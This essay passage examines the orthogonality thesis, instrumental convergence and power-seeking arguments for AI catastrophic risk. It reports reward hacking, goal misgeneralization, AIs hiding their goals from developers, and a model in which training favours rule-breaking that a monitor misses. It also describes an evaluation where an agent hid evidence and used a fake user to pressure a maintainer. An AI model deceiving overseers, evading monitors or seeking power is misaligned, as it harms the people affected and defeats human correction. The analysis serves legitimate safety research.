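| Growth in its own influence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Shutting itself down at once | Not if it can reach the switch | Yes | No | Probably | Yes | No |
| Making the number of apples on a table both even and odd | No | No | No | Not at this goal | Unclear | No |

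The entries under high capability are marked only "probably" because the realizability challenge is still open. But an agent with a catastrophic goal needs only to reach the threshold τ, so a moderate loss of efficiency would not change the verdicts.

Dung finds some support in current practice for thinking that a capable AI could have a goal like making paperclips. Developers can use reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for certain results, to make it excellent at earning more or less any reward, as long as the rewards aren't too rare. Even a large and sophisticated model can learn to maximize its score in a video game. Dung leaves open whether such a wide variety of rewards could also produce a superintelligence's ability to solve a wide range of complex real-world tasks. The example shows what is possible, but it is a poor forecast because there is little reason for anyone to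 train a powerful system to care only about paperclips.

**Profit** is a more realistic goal, because people already want AI systems to make money. Carlsmith mentions profits, clicks and likes as simple metrics that developers might use in place of what they really want. Companies show that the goal is tractable, but they are weaker evidence about a pure profit-maximiser, because human abilities limit them and human values guide them in ways that would not apply to a company made up entirely of AIs. A capable agent that cared only about profit would have reason to deceive regulators, or to take control of them if it could. Because profit requires an economy, people might survive but have no power, which would still be a catastrophe as defined here.

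Profit would remain on the list even if orthogonality failed quite badly. Another commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* suggests that models trained on large amounts of human text have a limited kind of orthogonality, and are good at pursuing any goal that people would plausibly have. Such models might be unable to pursue paperclip maximisation, but they could still pursue money or power, since many people have wanted those.

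In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) describe an AI with an internal memory unit that records its progress toward a goal. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities.) The AI discovers that it can raise the recorded number directly, without making any progress. They conclude that people were wrong about the AI's goal, which had always been to raise that number.

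Such an AI might be harmless if it cared only about the number right now, since it could set the number to the maximum and have nothing left to do. If it cared about keeping the number high forever, anyone who might reset the memory or turn off the power would be a threat. It could then keep adding defences for the same reason that Bostrom's agent keeps rechecking its 32 paperclips. Training can produce reward-seeking behaviour. In one of Carlsmith's examples, developers rewarded an AI for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race, and it learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. This example doesn't show whether a more capable system would care about its reward over the long term.

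Yudkowsky reports on Arbital that Christiano gives some significant probability to a related way for orthogonality to fail. Perhaps the only goals that can stay stable in powerful, practical AI systems are direct functions of what their sensors detect, because developers can't adequately supervise training for any others. The all-goals claim would then be false, but human-friendly goals might be among those that don't work, which Yudkowsky rightly calls bad news.

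**Influence.** An agent with this goal wants power for its own sake, so it needs no instrumental reason to seek it. Carlsmith suggests that an AI could come to value power this way if having power went along with good performance in training. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay that draws on the philosopher Nick Land, gives another reason an AI might have this goal. It concedes that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist, but argues that competition would favour agents that value intelligence and open options for their own sake. It also allows that a real superintelligence might be "dangerous, cold, and utterly indifferent to whether we survive". If the essay is right, an AI is less likely to pursue paperclips, the stock example in the catastrophic-risk argument, and more likely to pursue influence, so the argument's conclusion would still hold.

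An AI bought to do accounts would be misaligned if its goal were to shut itself down immediately, but it could achieve that goal in a moment and would then have no use for money, computers or allies. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building systems with this as their only final goal, partly to avoid some of the dangers of instrumental convergence. They also think it would create a trip wire, because an AI that became able to break through its restrictions would use that ability to shut itself down, thereby revealing that it had the ability.

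The danger returns if the AI can't reach its off switch, since it might then manipulate people into switching it off, perhaps by frightening them. Goldstein and Robinson argue that developers can overcome this problem. The wording of the goal also matters, because an agent that wanted to stay off forever would have a reason to prevent anyone from ever switching it on again, and a great deal of power could help it do that.

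Yudkowsky's example of a self-contradictory goal is to make the number of apples both even and odd. No action makes success more likely, so an agent that understood the goal would have no reason to do one thing rather than another. This goal is an exception only to the crudest version of the orthogonality thesis, because the all-goals claim covers only tractable goals. But a goal can be dangerous without being tractable. An agent that wanted the hash of the universe to be zero might seize every computer on Earth in a hopeless attempt to achieve it. Leaving such goals out just keeps the argument from depending on agents that pursue their goals incompetently.

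### Agents that change their own goals

Miller and colleagues offer a different kind of counterexample. An agent normally has a reason to protect its final goal, but they argue that an AI that has to deal with other powerful agents may do better by changing its goal.

Suppose an AI promises Alice a reward for doing it a favour. Alice refuses because she knows the AI will gain nothing by giving her the reward once the favour is done. If the AI could visibly rewrite its utility function so that it hated breaking promises, Alice would help, and the AI would be better off by the standards of its original goal. Bargaining can also give an AI a reason to change its goals. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, an agent that would suffer enormously from receiving less than $80 will probably get $80. If both agents have rewritten themselves in this way, both get nothing. A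 paperclip maximiser might even make itself hate green paperclips, so that its future enemies would make lots of them to hurt it.

In most such cases, the AI probably expects the change to its goal to serve its old goal, cares how other agents will treat it, and has a goal that those agents can at least partly observe. A smarter AI would understand more game theory and so would change its goal differently. Its goal would then depend on its intelligence, contrary to the orthogonality thesis.

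Miller and colleagues say their examples contradict only the strong version of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any goal is compatible with any level of intelligence in every environment. The examples leave intact their weak version, which requires only that there be some environment in which each combination is possible. (Yudkowsky's distinction between strong and weak orthogonality is a different one, about efficiency.) They don't dispute that an AI could have a goal as pointless as maximising paperclips. They also hold that the full thesis applies when an AI is by far the most powerful agent around, because it doesn't have to worry about how anyone treats it. A paperclip maximiser would be most dangerous to us in that situation.

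The AI has to get into that situation first, though, and their argument could provide some comfort about that step. Their paper opens with a story about a paperclip maximiser that is still weak enough for its programmers to turn it off. To win their trust, it gives their wishes the same weight as paperclips, and it later adds human flourishing to its goals. By the time it can turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. If most AIs went through something like this, catastrophic goals would tend to disappear before they became dangerous.

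The story is reassuring only if the programmers can tell what the AI's goal is. According to the story, the AI's best option at the start would have been to keep its goal and fool people into thinking it was friendly. An AI that could do this would have no reason to change its goal. So the story suggests catastrophe might be less likely if people can reliably read an AI's goals, but it doesn't show that a capable AI can't have a catastrophic goal.

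Fierce competition leads to a much more worrying result. Miller and colleagues imagine many AIs that have the same technology, need the same scarce resources and fail to agree on any limits to their competition. An AI that is slightly less competitive than its neighbours dies. Let p be the share of an AI's utility function devoted to influencing other agents. If a higher p brings in more resources, each AI has to raise p to keep up, and p approaches 1. The share left for nearly everything the AIs originally cared about, including paperclips, shrinks to almost nothing. The all-goals claim fails in such a world because very few goals can survive. But the remaining AIs are devoted to survival and influence, and they compete for resources that people also need.

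Häggström's later paper, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), gives a more peaceful example. A stronger AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures a paperclip maximiser and threatens to destroy it, along with every paperclip the stronger AI can find, unless the maximiser adopts the same goal. If the maximiser agrees, it will get 10^17 paperclips in a heap the size of the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. Agreeing leads to more paperclips, so the maximiser rewrites itself. This works only because a stronger and better-intentioned AI already exists.

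Häggström also suggests, following Armstrong, picturing an AI's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals and asking where such paths can end. If orthogonality holds, they can end almost anywhere. If there is one true morality that every intelligent agent is bound to discover and obey, they all end in the same place. There are many intermediate cases in which the paths have a limited set of end points, and designers would then have to start an AI on a path to a good one. A single catastrophic end point is enough for the some-goals claim. A catastrophic goal that an AI would eventually abandon could also be enough, if the AI held it long enough to do permanent damage.

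### Which arguments have orthogonality as a premise

Many descriptions of the catastrophic-risk argument make orthogonality a premise. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) says that views about the risk from superintelligence "frequently hinge on" orthogonality and instrumental convergence. Häggström discusses a reconstruction of the argument by the philosophers Müller and Cannon that has only two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is orthogonality, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. Müller and Cannon tentatively reject this argument, but Häggström defends it and thinks it captures an important part of how many researchers see the risk.

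A post introducing Müller and Cannon's paper, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, gives the argument's conclusion as the claim that a superintelligence might have a goal at odds with human existence. The second premise is broader than this conclusion requires. The conclusion would still follow if the premise were only that some goal of that kind can go with superintelligence. Müller and Cannon object instead that the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses.

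Bostrom's 2012 paper also openly relies on orthogonality, but its conclusions are modest. For example, it concludes that we can't "blithely assume" that a superintelligence will necessarily share the values people associate with wisdom, such as scientific curiosity and benevolent concern for others. A single possible superintelligence that cares only about digits of pi would refute that assumption. Bostrom then uses instrumental convergence to argue that we can't assume such an agent would leave us alone either. The breadth of the orthogonality thesis matters more for another problem in the paper, predicting what a superintelligence will do. If it could have almost any final goal, it helps to know that agents with very different goals would have reason to seek the same means.

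Carlsmith's report bases its argument on six premises, none of which is the orthogonality thesis. It starts from the systems that people will have reason to build and deploy, rather than from the agents that could exist, as Bostrom does. The premise about alignment is that building systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways on any input they would meet in use will be much harder than building systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy. The next premise is that some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. A proof that paperclip maximisers are impossible would not refute either premise.

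Carlsmith also states instrumental convergence differently from Bostrom, whose version covers a wide range of final goals. Carlsmith starts with an AI that is already planning strategically in pursuit of a problematic objective, and predicts that it will by default seek power in some circumstances. He calls this an empirical claim that could turn out to be false.

The argument still depends on the some-goals claim. If every goal that could lead an AI to disempower humanity also made the AI too weak to do it, Carlsmith's premise about disempowerment would be false. But Carlsmith doesn't have to defend the some-goals claim separately, because it follows from the more specific premises. Carlsmith also relies on a narrow separation between intelligence and goals when discussing how to control an AI's objectives. Carlsmith thinks that a capable AI will probably understand what we want, and that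 the hard part is making it pursue those things for their own sake. This is a problem only if an AI can understand human wishes without sharing them. It doesn't matter whether an AI could care about something arbitrary like limericks.

### Possible and probable

All five conditions concern what could happen, so a goal that arose in one training run out of a billion would meet them as well as one that arose often. Häggström reasons that a risk is a nonzero probability that something will go wrong, so uncertainty about the argument's premises lowers the risk without removing it. This is true, but the probability could still be one in three or one in a trillion. Häggström denies that "nonzero" is meant to suggest a tiny number, and puts the risk of an AI catastrophe within a hundred years at about 10%. Carlsmith estimated about 5% by 2070, and raised this to more than 10% in 2022. Carlsmith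 reached the original figure by giving each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. Those probabilities depend on judgements about incentives, training and deployment.

Dung ends a defence of the full orthogonality thesis with a similar restriction, that the risk is significant if superintelligence is likely to exist and it is very difficult to give it harmless goals. Dung calls both strong assumptions. Thorstad doubts that anyone has justified the further assumption that misaligned systems would seek power to a catastrophic degree. Showing that one suitable goal exists doesn't help justify any of these assumptions.

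## The view that the argument needs likely goals, not merely possible ones

A catastrophe can be possible and still be very unlikely. The pollster who asked effective altruists how they read the orthogonality thesis complains that people use it to defend three different claims. The weakest is that a highly intelligent AI could be hostile to human interests. The second is that the AI we actually build has a substantial chance of being hostile. The strongest is that a hostile AI is almost certain, because intelligence and goals are almost unrelated. The pollster thinks the first claim is easy to defend, the second is plausible but needs its own evidence, and the third is very hard to defend.

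The pollster accuses defenders of switching between these claims. When the pollster questioned the level of risk, several effective altruists responded by paraphrasing Bostrom's line about orthogonal axes. That line is about which agents could exist, so it doesn't address which agents we will get.

Armstrong's wording also makes it easy to confuse possible goals with likely ones. He first claims that highly intelligent agents with more or less any final goal can exist, then restates this as high intelligence putting "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals. He probably meant that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, but a reader could easily think he meant that a clever agent is about equally likely to have any goal. Armstrong also argues against an extreme view, that every superintelligence people design would have one of a small set of goals. Someone could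 reject that view and still expect most superintelligences to have similar goals, as most humans do.

The criticism that the argument shows only that dangerous goals are possible, not that they are likely, applies more to casual conversation than to the best published arguments. Carlsmith and Dung both treat the difficulty of giving an AI safe goals as a separate premise.

Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that every highly capable AI has to be benevolent, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if that is false. Your overall estimate is then 4%, and a perfect proof that capable AIs can have catastrophic goals would raise it to 5%. If you had been 99% sure of automatic benevolence, the same proof would raise your estimate a hundredfold, from 0.05% to 5%. So the some-goals claim matters a great deal to people who expect intelligence to bring benevolence by itself, and hardly at all to people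 who already doubt that. The proof doesn't help anyone decide whether 5% was the right figure.

The pollster takes no view on that figure but gives reasons why it might be low. The most important is that software engineers overwhelmingly do not want to wipe out the world, so if motives compatible with human life are about as easy to build as any others, most AIs will have them. Developers might also mostly build AIs that provide limited services, rather than agents that pursue open-ended goals. Both could be true even if a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser is possible.

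### From useful power to catastrophic power

Thorstad makes a similar complaint about instrumental convergence, and separates two claims in Bostrom's statement of it. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Bostrom infers Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization, but the inference can fail when an agent has several goals and won't sacrifice all the others to one of them. Thorstad's example is his own refusal to rob a bank.

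Goal Pursuit also leaves open how much power an agent would seek. The catastrophic-risk argument needs the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably seek power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Most people want a salary, far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anyone seeks total and permanent control over humanity. Carlsmith's point about the billion-dollar cheque, that people may hold back only because power is hard to get, explains part of this pattern, but Thorstad thinks most people also find the prospect of ruling the world unappealing in itself.

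Defenders often get from Goal Pursuit to catastrophe by arguing that people will deploy misaligned AIs and that misaligned AIs would seek power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad replies that "misaligned" has to mean something much stronger in the second claim than in the first. It would not be surprising if developers deployed an AI that values green tea slightly too much, but such an AI could still care enormously about human freedom.

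Thorstad names the two kinds of misalignment that would be serious enough for the argument. In catastrophic underweighting, the AI cares far too little about some kinds of human disempowerment. In rapid swamping, it values something else so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh disempowerment.

The green-tea example is less comforting when the amounts are large. Suppose an AI loses a million points if humans are disempowered and gains a thousandth of a point for each extra cup of green tea people drink. If taking over would lead people to drink an extra million cups, the AI would gain only a thousand points, so it would leave us in charge. If taking over would lead eight billion people to drink one extra cup each, it would gain eight million points and would prefer to take over. The AI's goal is the same in both cases, so whether a small flaw in the goal leads to takeover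 depends on how much the AI can achieve and whether the value it places on extra tea levels off. This makes "slightly too much value" a poor guide to safety in a very capable system, though Thorstad's definition of swamping allows for the problem by referring to feasible levels of achievement.

### Theorems about keeping options open

Some researchers have tried to prove that agents will tend to seek power. Thorstad concentrates on a model that Alex Turner and colleagues published in 2021, three years before Turner's *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. The model defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

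Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s) − R(s)].

Here, s is the agent's situation, V\*(s) is the value of the best plan from there, and R(s) is the immediate reward for being there. The formula subtracts R(s) because power concerns only the future. E is an average over the rewards the agent might have. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent cares about later rewards, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

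In Thorstad's illustration, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right that offers slightly more options, or shut itself down for good. Each of these states has a reward, and the rewards can be shuffled among the states in certain allowed ways. Turner and colleagues prove that, whatever the initial rewards, at least as many of the allowed shuffles favour the right-hand room over the left as favour the left over the right, and at least as many favour the left-hand room over shutdown as favour shutdown over the left-hand room. In that sense, "most" reward functions favour keeping options open.

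Thorstad's first objection is that power of this kind needn't threaten anyone. An agent that wants to benefit humanity or save the whales also wants to be in a good position to do so.

A more damaging objection is that the shuffles don't describe anything that happens to an agent. Suppose an agent assigns a reward of 3 to being shut down, 2 to each of two places in the left-hand room and 1 to each of two places in the right-hand room. It will shut itself down. Swapping the 3 with one of the 1s would produce an agent that goes right, but the original agent doesn't have the swapped rewards, and the theorem gives no reason to think it nearly did. Thorstad makes the point with a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which Thorstad values at 1, and robbing her, at −100. Swapping the two values would produce someone who prefers to rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the options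 produces many more shuffles that favour crime, without making it any more likely that Thorstad would have grown up to be a criminal.

Thorstad also imagines Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland replaces the single shutdown state and is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If we believe that, we have an easy way to make AIs harmless. If we instead think a sensible agent would see Dreamland's states as much alike, we can't draw conclusions from the number of states, as the original result about shutdown did. The second response is surely right, so the theorem is weak evidence about real systems.

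In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) calls a related weakness of these theorems "designer neutrality". The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build AI, so they show at most that designers need to use some judgement. Whether good judgement would be enough depends on how designers train AI systems.

### How training could produce a catastrophic goal

Defenders can use two well-known kinds of training failure to argue that the required goals are likely, without counting goals. One is reward misspecification, in which developers reward something other than what they want. In one simple simulation, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head, which hid the dry tomatoes, and stopped watering.

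In goal misgeneralization, the reward can be correct, but the agent learns a different goal that happened to earn the same reward in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys. It learned to pursue the keys as well as the chests. When the researchers put it in places with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests.

Developers could correct such goals if they noticed them, but noticing them may be hard because advanced systems are difficult to interpret. Thorstad also accepts that an AI with bad goals would have a reason to hide them. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's view that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for.

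Thorstad grants that both kinds of failure will happen to some degree, but doubts that they will be anywhere near severe enough for the argument to work. A crude goal is dangerous mainly when a system takes it literally. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines telling a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives every living person tumours so that it can test millions of drugs. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that was far from the best available, it rejected the plan because the aim was to save lives and end suffering. It also rejected collecting keys and ignoring chests. Thorstad expects misgeneralization to become rarer and milder as systems train on a wider range of situations, and points out that many known examples involve very simple systems.

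Defenders answer that an AI can understand a goal without adopting it, just as a con artist understands honesty without being honest. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, repeats an old summary of the problem: "the genie knows but doesn't care". Thorstad (2024) drew the same distinction, writing that existing systems can reproduce many human moral judgements but treating whether a superintelligence would be moved by them as a separate question. It is reasonable to expect an argument from anyone who predicts that it wouldn't be moved, but GPT-4o's answers don't establish that it would be, because they show only what the model says when asked.

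Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, explains how training could produce an AI that understands safety rules when asked about them but doesn't follow them when it acts. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for completing a task by breaking a safety rule, and 6 points for the best it can do within the rule. A monitor catches one violation in five and deducts 15 points each time. Breaking the rule then earns

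10 − (1/5 × 15) = 7 points

on average, so training favours breaking it. A better understanding of the rule helps the agent to avoid being caught. Extra training in good behaviour may not solve this, because an agent that can tell such training apart from ordinary work can learn to obey only during the training.

Experiments with language models give this some support. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes models that, after being rewarded for breaking their rules, still remembered the rules but argued that they didn't apply. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, put four models in a text version of the tomato world, and three of them scored better on the visible reward than on the hidden measure of what the designers wanted. Nobody had told the models what the task was for, which weakens this result as evidence against Thorstad. In a boat-race game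 from the same collection, telling one model the objective helped it a lot, though it still did much worse than it could have.

An AI that understands what people want may also be more likely to adopt it as a goal. Carlsmith compares AI training with natural selection, which could not have made our ancestors care about spreading their genes as such, because they had no concept of genetic fitness. Language models learn what helpfulness and honesty mean from human text early in their training, so those concepts are available when developers start to shape the models' motives. Thorstad's reply therefore works well against Russell's literal-minded machine, but less well against an AI that knows exactly what people meant and has learned that doing something else earns more reward.

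### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's ratings of their answers. In November 2026, he began a series of public lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems with goals of their own would control what happens on Earth, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. The following week, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that the risk over the next year is closer to 10% than to 1%.

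According to Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), this is because training of this kind gives an AI an incentive to get a high score rather than teaching it to help people. Field attributes this view to both Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton added that an AI that gives answers people like isn't necessarily pursuing the goals they intended.

Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. As Field recounts it, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer stood in its way, the agent hid evidence of what it had done and used a second agent, posing as a user of the product, to persuade the maintainer that the request was reasonable. An agent that does this has a fairly good idea of what the maintainer would object to, so ignorance of human wishes doesn't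 explain its behaviour.

In the comments on Arbital, Christiano had criticised the usual defence of the orthogonality thesis for showing nothing about efficient agents. The warning in Toronto is consistent with that criticism, because it relies on how companies train AI and not on the range of goals a superintelligence could have. This is the right kind of evidence for the likely-goals claim, but Thorstad's demand still applies. Someone has to show that an AI trained for high scores would want them, or something else, strongly enough to disempower people. The percentages are Christiano's own judgements about that and much else, and other experts could accept the same facts about training and arrive at lower percentages.

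Christiano told Patel that the aim is a superintelligence that does what we ask in the way we mean it. He expects better grading of AI systems' work to help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current method has a better than even chance of letting us control a superintelligence. How worrying that is depends partly on how closely developers have to meet that aim.

### Small errors in a thin region

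A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* describes, without necessarily endorsing, a pessimistic view on which developers would have to get an AI's goal almost exactly right. On this view, each possible goal is a point in a space with a huge number of dimensions, one for every way in which goals can differ. The goals that humanity could survive form a thin thread winding through the space. A fairly weak AI starts with a useful goal on the thread, and its goal shifts slightly as developers make it more capable. If the thread has no thickness, any movement across it rather than along it, however tiny, leads to a goal that humanity wouldn't survive.

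This argument requires much less than the all-goals claim. Suppose the AI's design allows its goal to shift in only three directions out of a thousand. The vast majority of goals are then out of reach, but the AI's goal will still almost certainly leave the thin survivable region unless all three directions run along it. To answer this argument, a critic must therefore show that the AI's design or competence keeps its goal within that region, not just that it greatly restricts the goal.

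Everything depends on how thick that region is compared with the errors. Suppose a goal shifts by about 0.01 in each of 100 independent directions across the thread. The shifts combine to a distance of about

0.01 × √100 = 0.1.

That is enough to move outside a thread with a radius of 0.05, but not one with a radius of 0.5. The commenter notes that the argument fails if the survivable region is large and extends in every direction.

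There are good reasons to think that the region of survivable goals extends in every direction, at least for AIs of limited power. Another participant in the same discussion mentions an AI with an overwhelming urge to shut itself down, which we would survive even though its goal is nothing like ours. Thorstad's two conditions also suggest that the region extends this way. In Thorstad's terms, an AI stays safe as long as it counts our disempowerment as a greater loss than anything it could gain by disempowering us. If the loss is a million points and the possible gain is a thousand, small errors in those numbers or in the AI's other preferences won't matter. The survivable region is then everything on one side of a boundary, and most goals on that side aren't close to the boundary.

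However, the boundary can move, so a region that is thick for a weak system could be thin for a very powerful one. In the green-tea example, the AI became dangerous because the amount it could gain grew from a thousand points to eight million, while its goal stayed the same.

Carlsmith thinks the region's size also depends on what we want the AI to do. He accepts that the region is very small for an AI that would reshape the whole future according to its own values, with nobody able to correct it. Even slightly wrong values could then lead to a world we would consider almost worthless. But he thinks there is much more room for error if the AI only has to follow instructions and turn down opportunities to seize power. Carlsmith compares this to recognising cats. A system can recognise cats in unfamiliar photographs even if its concept of a cat differs somewhat from ours. To create the most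 cat-like image possible, it would need a concept much closer to ours, because a search for the extreme case would exploit any difference.

For example, an AI might refuse to deceive people because of "schmonesty", a made-up concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. Carlsmith argues that this AI could be as safe as an honest one if the two concepts also agree in the dangerous situations it actually faces. But he admits that strange concepts make an AI's behaviour harder to predict, and that an AI pursuing a long-term goal might look for ways around its constraints. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives to turn down power, though he is more optimistic than Yudkowsky that it might work.

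The likely size of the errors is just as uncertain. In *but exactly how complex and fragile*, the AI researcher Katja Grace suggests that machine learning could get much closer to human values than a written description would, just as it produces much better faces than anyone could specify by hand. But closeness depends on how we measure it. Two goals that sound almost identical in English could be far apart in a network's internal representation, and a small change to the network could give it a goal we would describe very differently.

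In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) considers most current language models fairly well aligned. If he had to choose between what Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what a typical human would want, he would find it a close call but would probably choose Claude. He is still very worried about aligning future systems.

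## The view that competence cannot be cheaply separated from goals

A catastrophic goal is dangerous only if an agent that has it can also be highly capable. The realizability challenge casts doubt on whether such an agent can be built, because the only agents that can clearly take any goal need infeasible amounts of computing power. By itself, this is only a gap in the evidence. To turn it into a positive objection, a critic has to describe something that would make efficient agents better at pursuing some goals than others. Competence and goals would then be bundled, meaning that high competence would come only or mostly with goals of a certain kind.

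Critics have proposed several reasons why an AI's competence might depend on its goals, and these reasons differ in which goals the AI would pursue less competently. Being worse at pursuing paperclip-making is reassuring only if the AI would also be worse at pursuing profit, influence and any other goal that could lead it to disempower people.

### Stored behaviour

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Orthogonality is expensive* that efficient systems usually don't keep their goals in a separate part. If an agent has a separate world model, planner and objective, one can be replaced without changing the others, but the agent has to plan afresh at every step, which takes a lot of computation. Many systems that learn from rewards skip the planning and instead learn directly which actions or situations tend to lead to reward, storing the result in their weights.

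Suppose a delivery robot can take any of a million routes to a customer. If it compares them all before each trip, it will make ten billion comparisons over 10,000 trips. If it compares them once and remembers the fastest, it will make only a million. But the remembered route is useful only while the goal is speed. If the robot's owner decides it should avoid schools instead, it has to make another million comparisons or follow a route that may be terrible for the new goal.

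Some systems lose even more flexibility because they learn only the facts that affect their reward. Millidge gives the example of early deep Q-learning, in which a network learned to estimate the value of each action directly from rewards. If the colour of a door never affected a robot's score, such a network might not represent colours at all, and it would need new training for a goal that involved them. Full flexibility takes a lot of resources because an agent has to keep information that is useless for its present goal, in case another goal needs it.

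This sounds like an argument against the orthogonality thesis, but Millidge distinguishes between two kinds of orthogonality. Orthogonality in design means that we can build an agent for any goal. Orthogonality at runtime means that a single agent can switch between arbitrary goals while it is running. Millidge challenges only orthogonality at runtime. (This was originally in a footnote. Millidge moved it into the main text after a reader found the post very confusing without it, and agreed that the idea needed a better name, perhaps "well factoredness".)

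Orthogonality in design still holds because specialising in one goal takes little computation, whichever goal it is. A robot built from the start to avoid schools would need the same million comparisons as one built for speed. So stored behaviour is no reason to think that e(paperclips), the relative efficiency of paperclip-making, is low.

It does handicap agents whose goals change after they have learned a lot, including an AI whose developers find a flaw in its goal and try to fix the flaw. One commenter on the essay expected that an agent that had learned to play games would be easy to align with power-seeking and hard to align with banter, and that the reverse would be true of a chatbot. The commenter inferred that alignment would get harder once developers moved from chatbots to agents that make long-term plans.

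A dangerous agent can't be too specialised, though. Even if it wants only paperclips, it may have to raise money, design a mine and break into a computer network along the way. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that can achieve a wide enough variety of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. The goals in their theorem are sequences of up to n steps, or choices between such sequences. The agent's chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the probability that a certain action leads from one state of the environment to another. Someone who knows how the agent would act on each goal can then work out P with an error of at most

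√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and see which it pursues. A competent agent will tend to pursue the one it is more likely to achieve, so enough of these choices reveal the probabilities. Suppose an action works half the time and the agent's success rate is within 10% of the best possible. If the agent can manage goals of 101 steps, its choices reveal the action's probability of working to within about 0.075, and if it can manage 10,001 steps, to within about 0.0075. An agent that cares only about the next step can behave perfectly without revealing anything useful about these probabilities.

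So a very versatile agent can't have discarded most of what it would need to know for other goals. This answers only the most extreme version of Millidge's argument. The theorem assumes a finite world that the agent can fully observe, and it starts with an agent that already accepts many goals. It shows that the agent's behaviour contains the information, but not that the agent could easily use it for a new final goal, since replacing stored behaviour could take a lot of work.

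*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* makes the more ambitious claim that an agent needs values to decide what deserves its attention. Searching every sequence of actions is infeasible even in chess, and real situations have even more possibilities. Animals cope because their many values direct their attention, so an animal approaching something may flee when it hears a twig crack. According to the paper, an agent that judged everything by its effect on a single goal would lose this guidance. A paperclip maximiser that tried to eliminate every obstacle would have to consider hurricanes, termites, sunspots and nesting birds, and all the ways its precautions might interfere with each other.

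No agent could do this exhaustively, but none has to. Chess programs have one final goal and beat every human player. They learn which positions to examine based on which ones tend to lead to wins. An agent needs some filter like this, but the filter doesn't have to consist of extra final goals. If the objection did work, it would apply equally to an agent devoted only to protecting human life and one devoted only to paperclips.

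### Values that shift with understanding

Millidge argues that goals can be hard to change on purpose. In 2024, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor argued for the obliqueness thesis, which holds that goals also change without anyone intending it as an agent becomes more intelligent. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* builds on this idea.

The name comes from picturing intelligence and values as directions on a graph. If they are orthogonal, an agent can become more intelligent without its values changing, and if they are diagonal, all agents' final goals converge on one point as their intelligence grows. Taylor rejects both views and thinks values shift with intelligence but don't all end up in the same place. Taylor's rough guess is that the true angle is three degrees from diagonal, though Taylor admits it is unclear what question this is an answer to.

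One of Taylor's arguments starts from the limits on real agents' thinking. The ideal agent in the usual defence of orthogonality assigns a probability and a utility to every outcome. No agent can do all those calculations in a complex world, so real agents approximate, and unintelligent ones approximate badly. Their preferences may be too inconsistent to fit any utility function. For example, an agent might prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and pay a dollar for each swap. Anyone could trade it through all three drinks and back to the first, collecting three dollars each time. A smarter agent would probably notice this and revise its preferences. Low intelligence therefore fits awkwardly with perfectly consistent values, as does high intelligence with very inconsistent ones.

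This is an exception to the claim that any goal can go with any level of intelligence, but it hardly affects the catastrophic-risk argument. A reply in the Arbital discussion pointed out that excluding circular preferences still leaves both friendly agents and paperclip maximisers. Ranking outcomes by the number of paperclips is consistent. The exception does add uncertainty about which preferences an inconsistent agent will end up with. The agent with the drinks could become consistent by reversing any one of its three preferences, and its intelligence doesn't determine which one.

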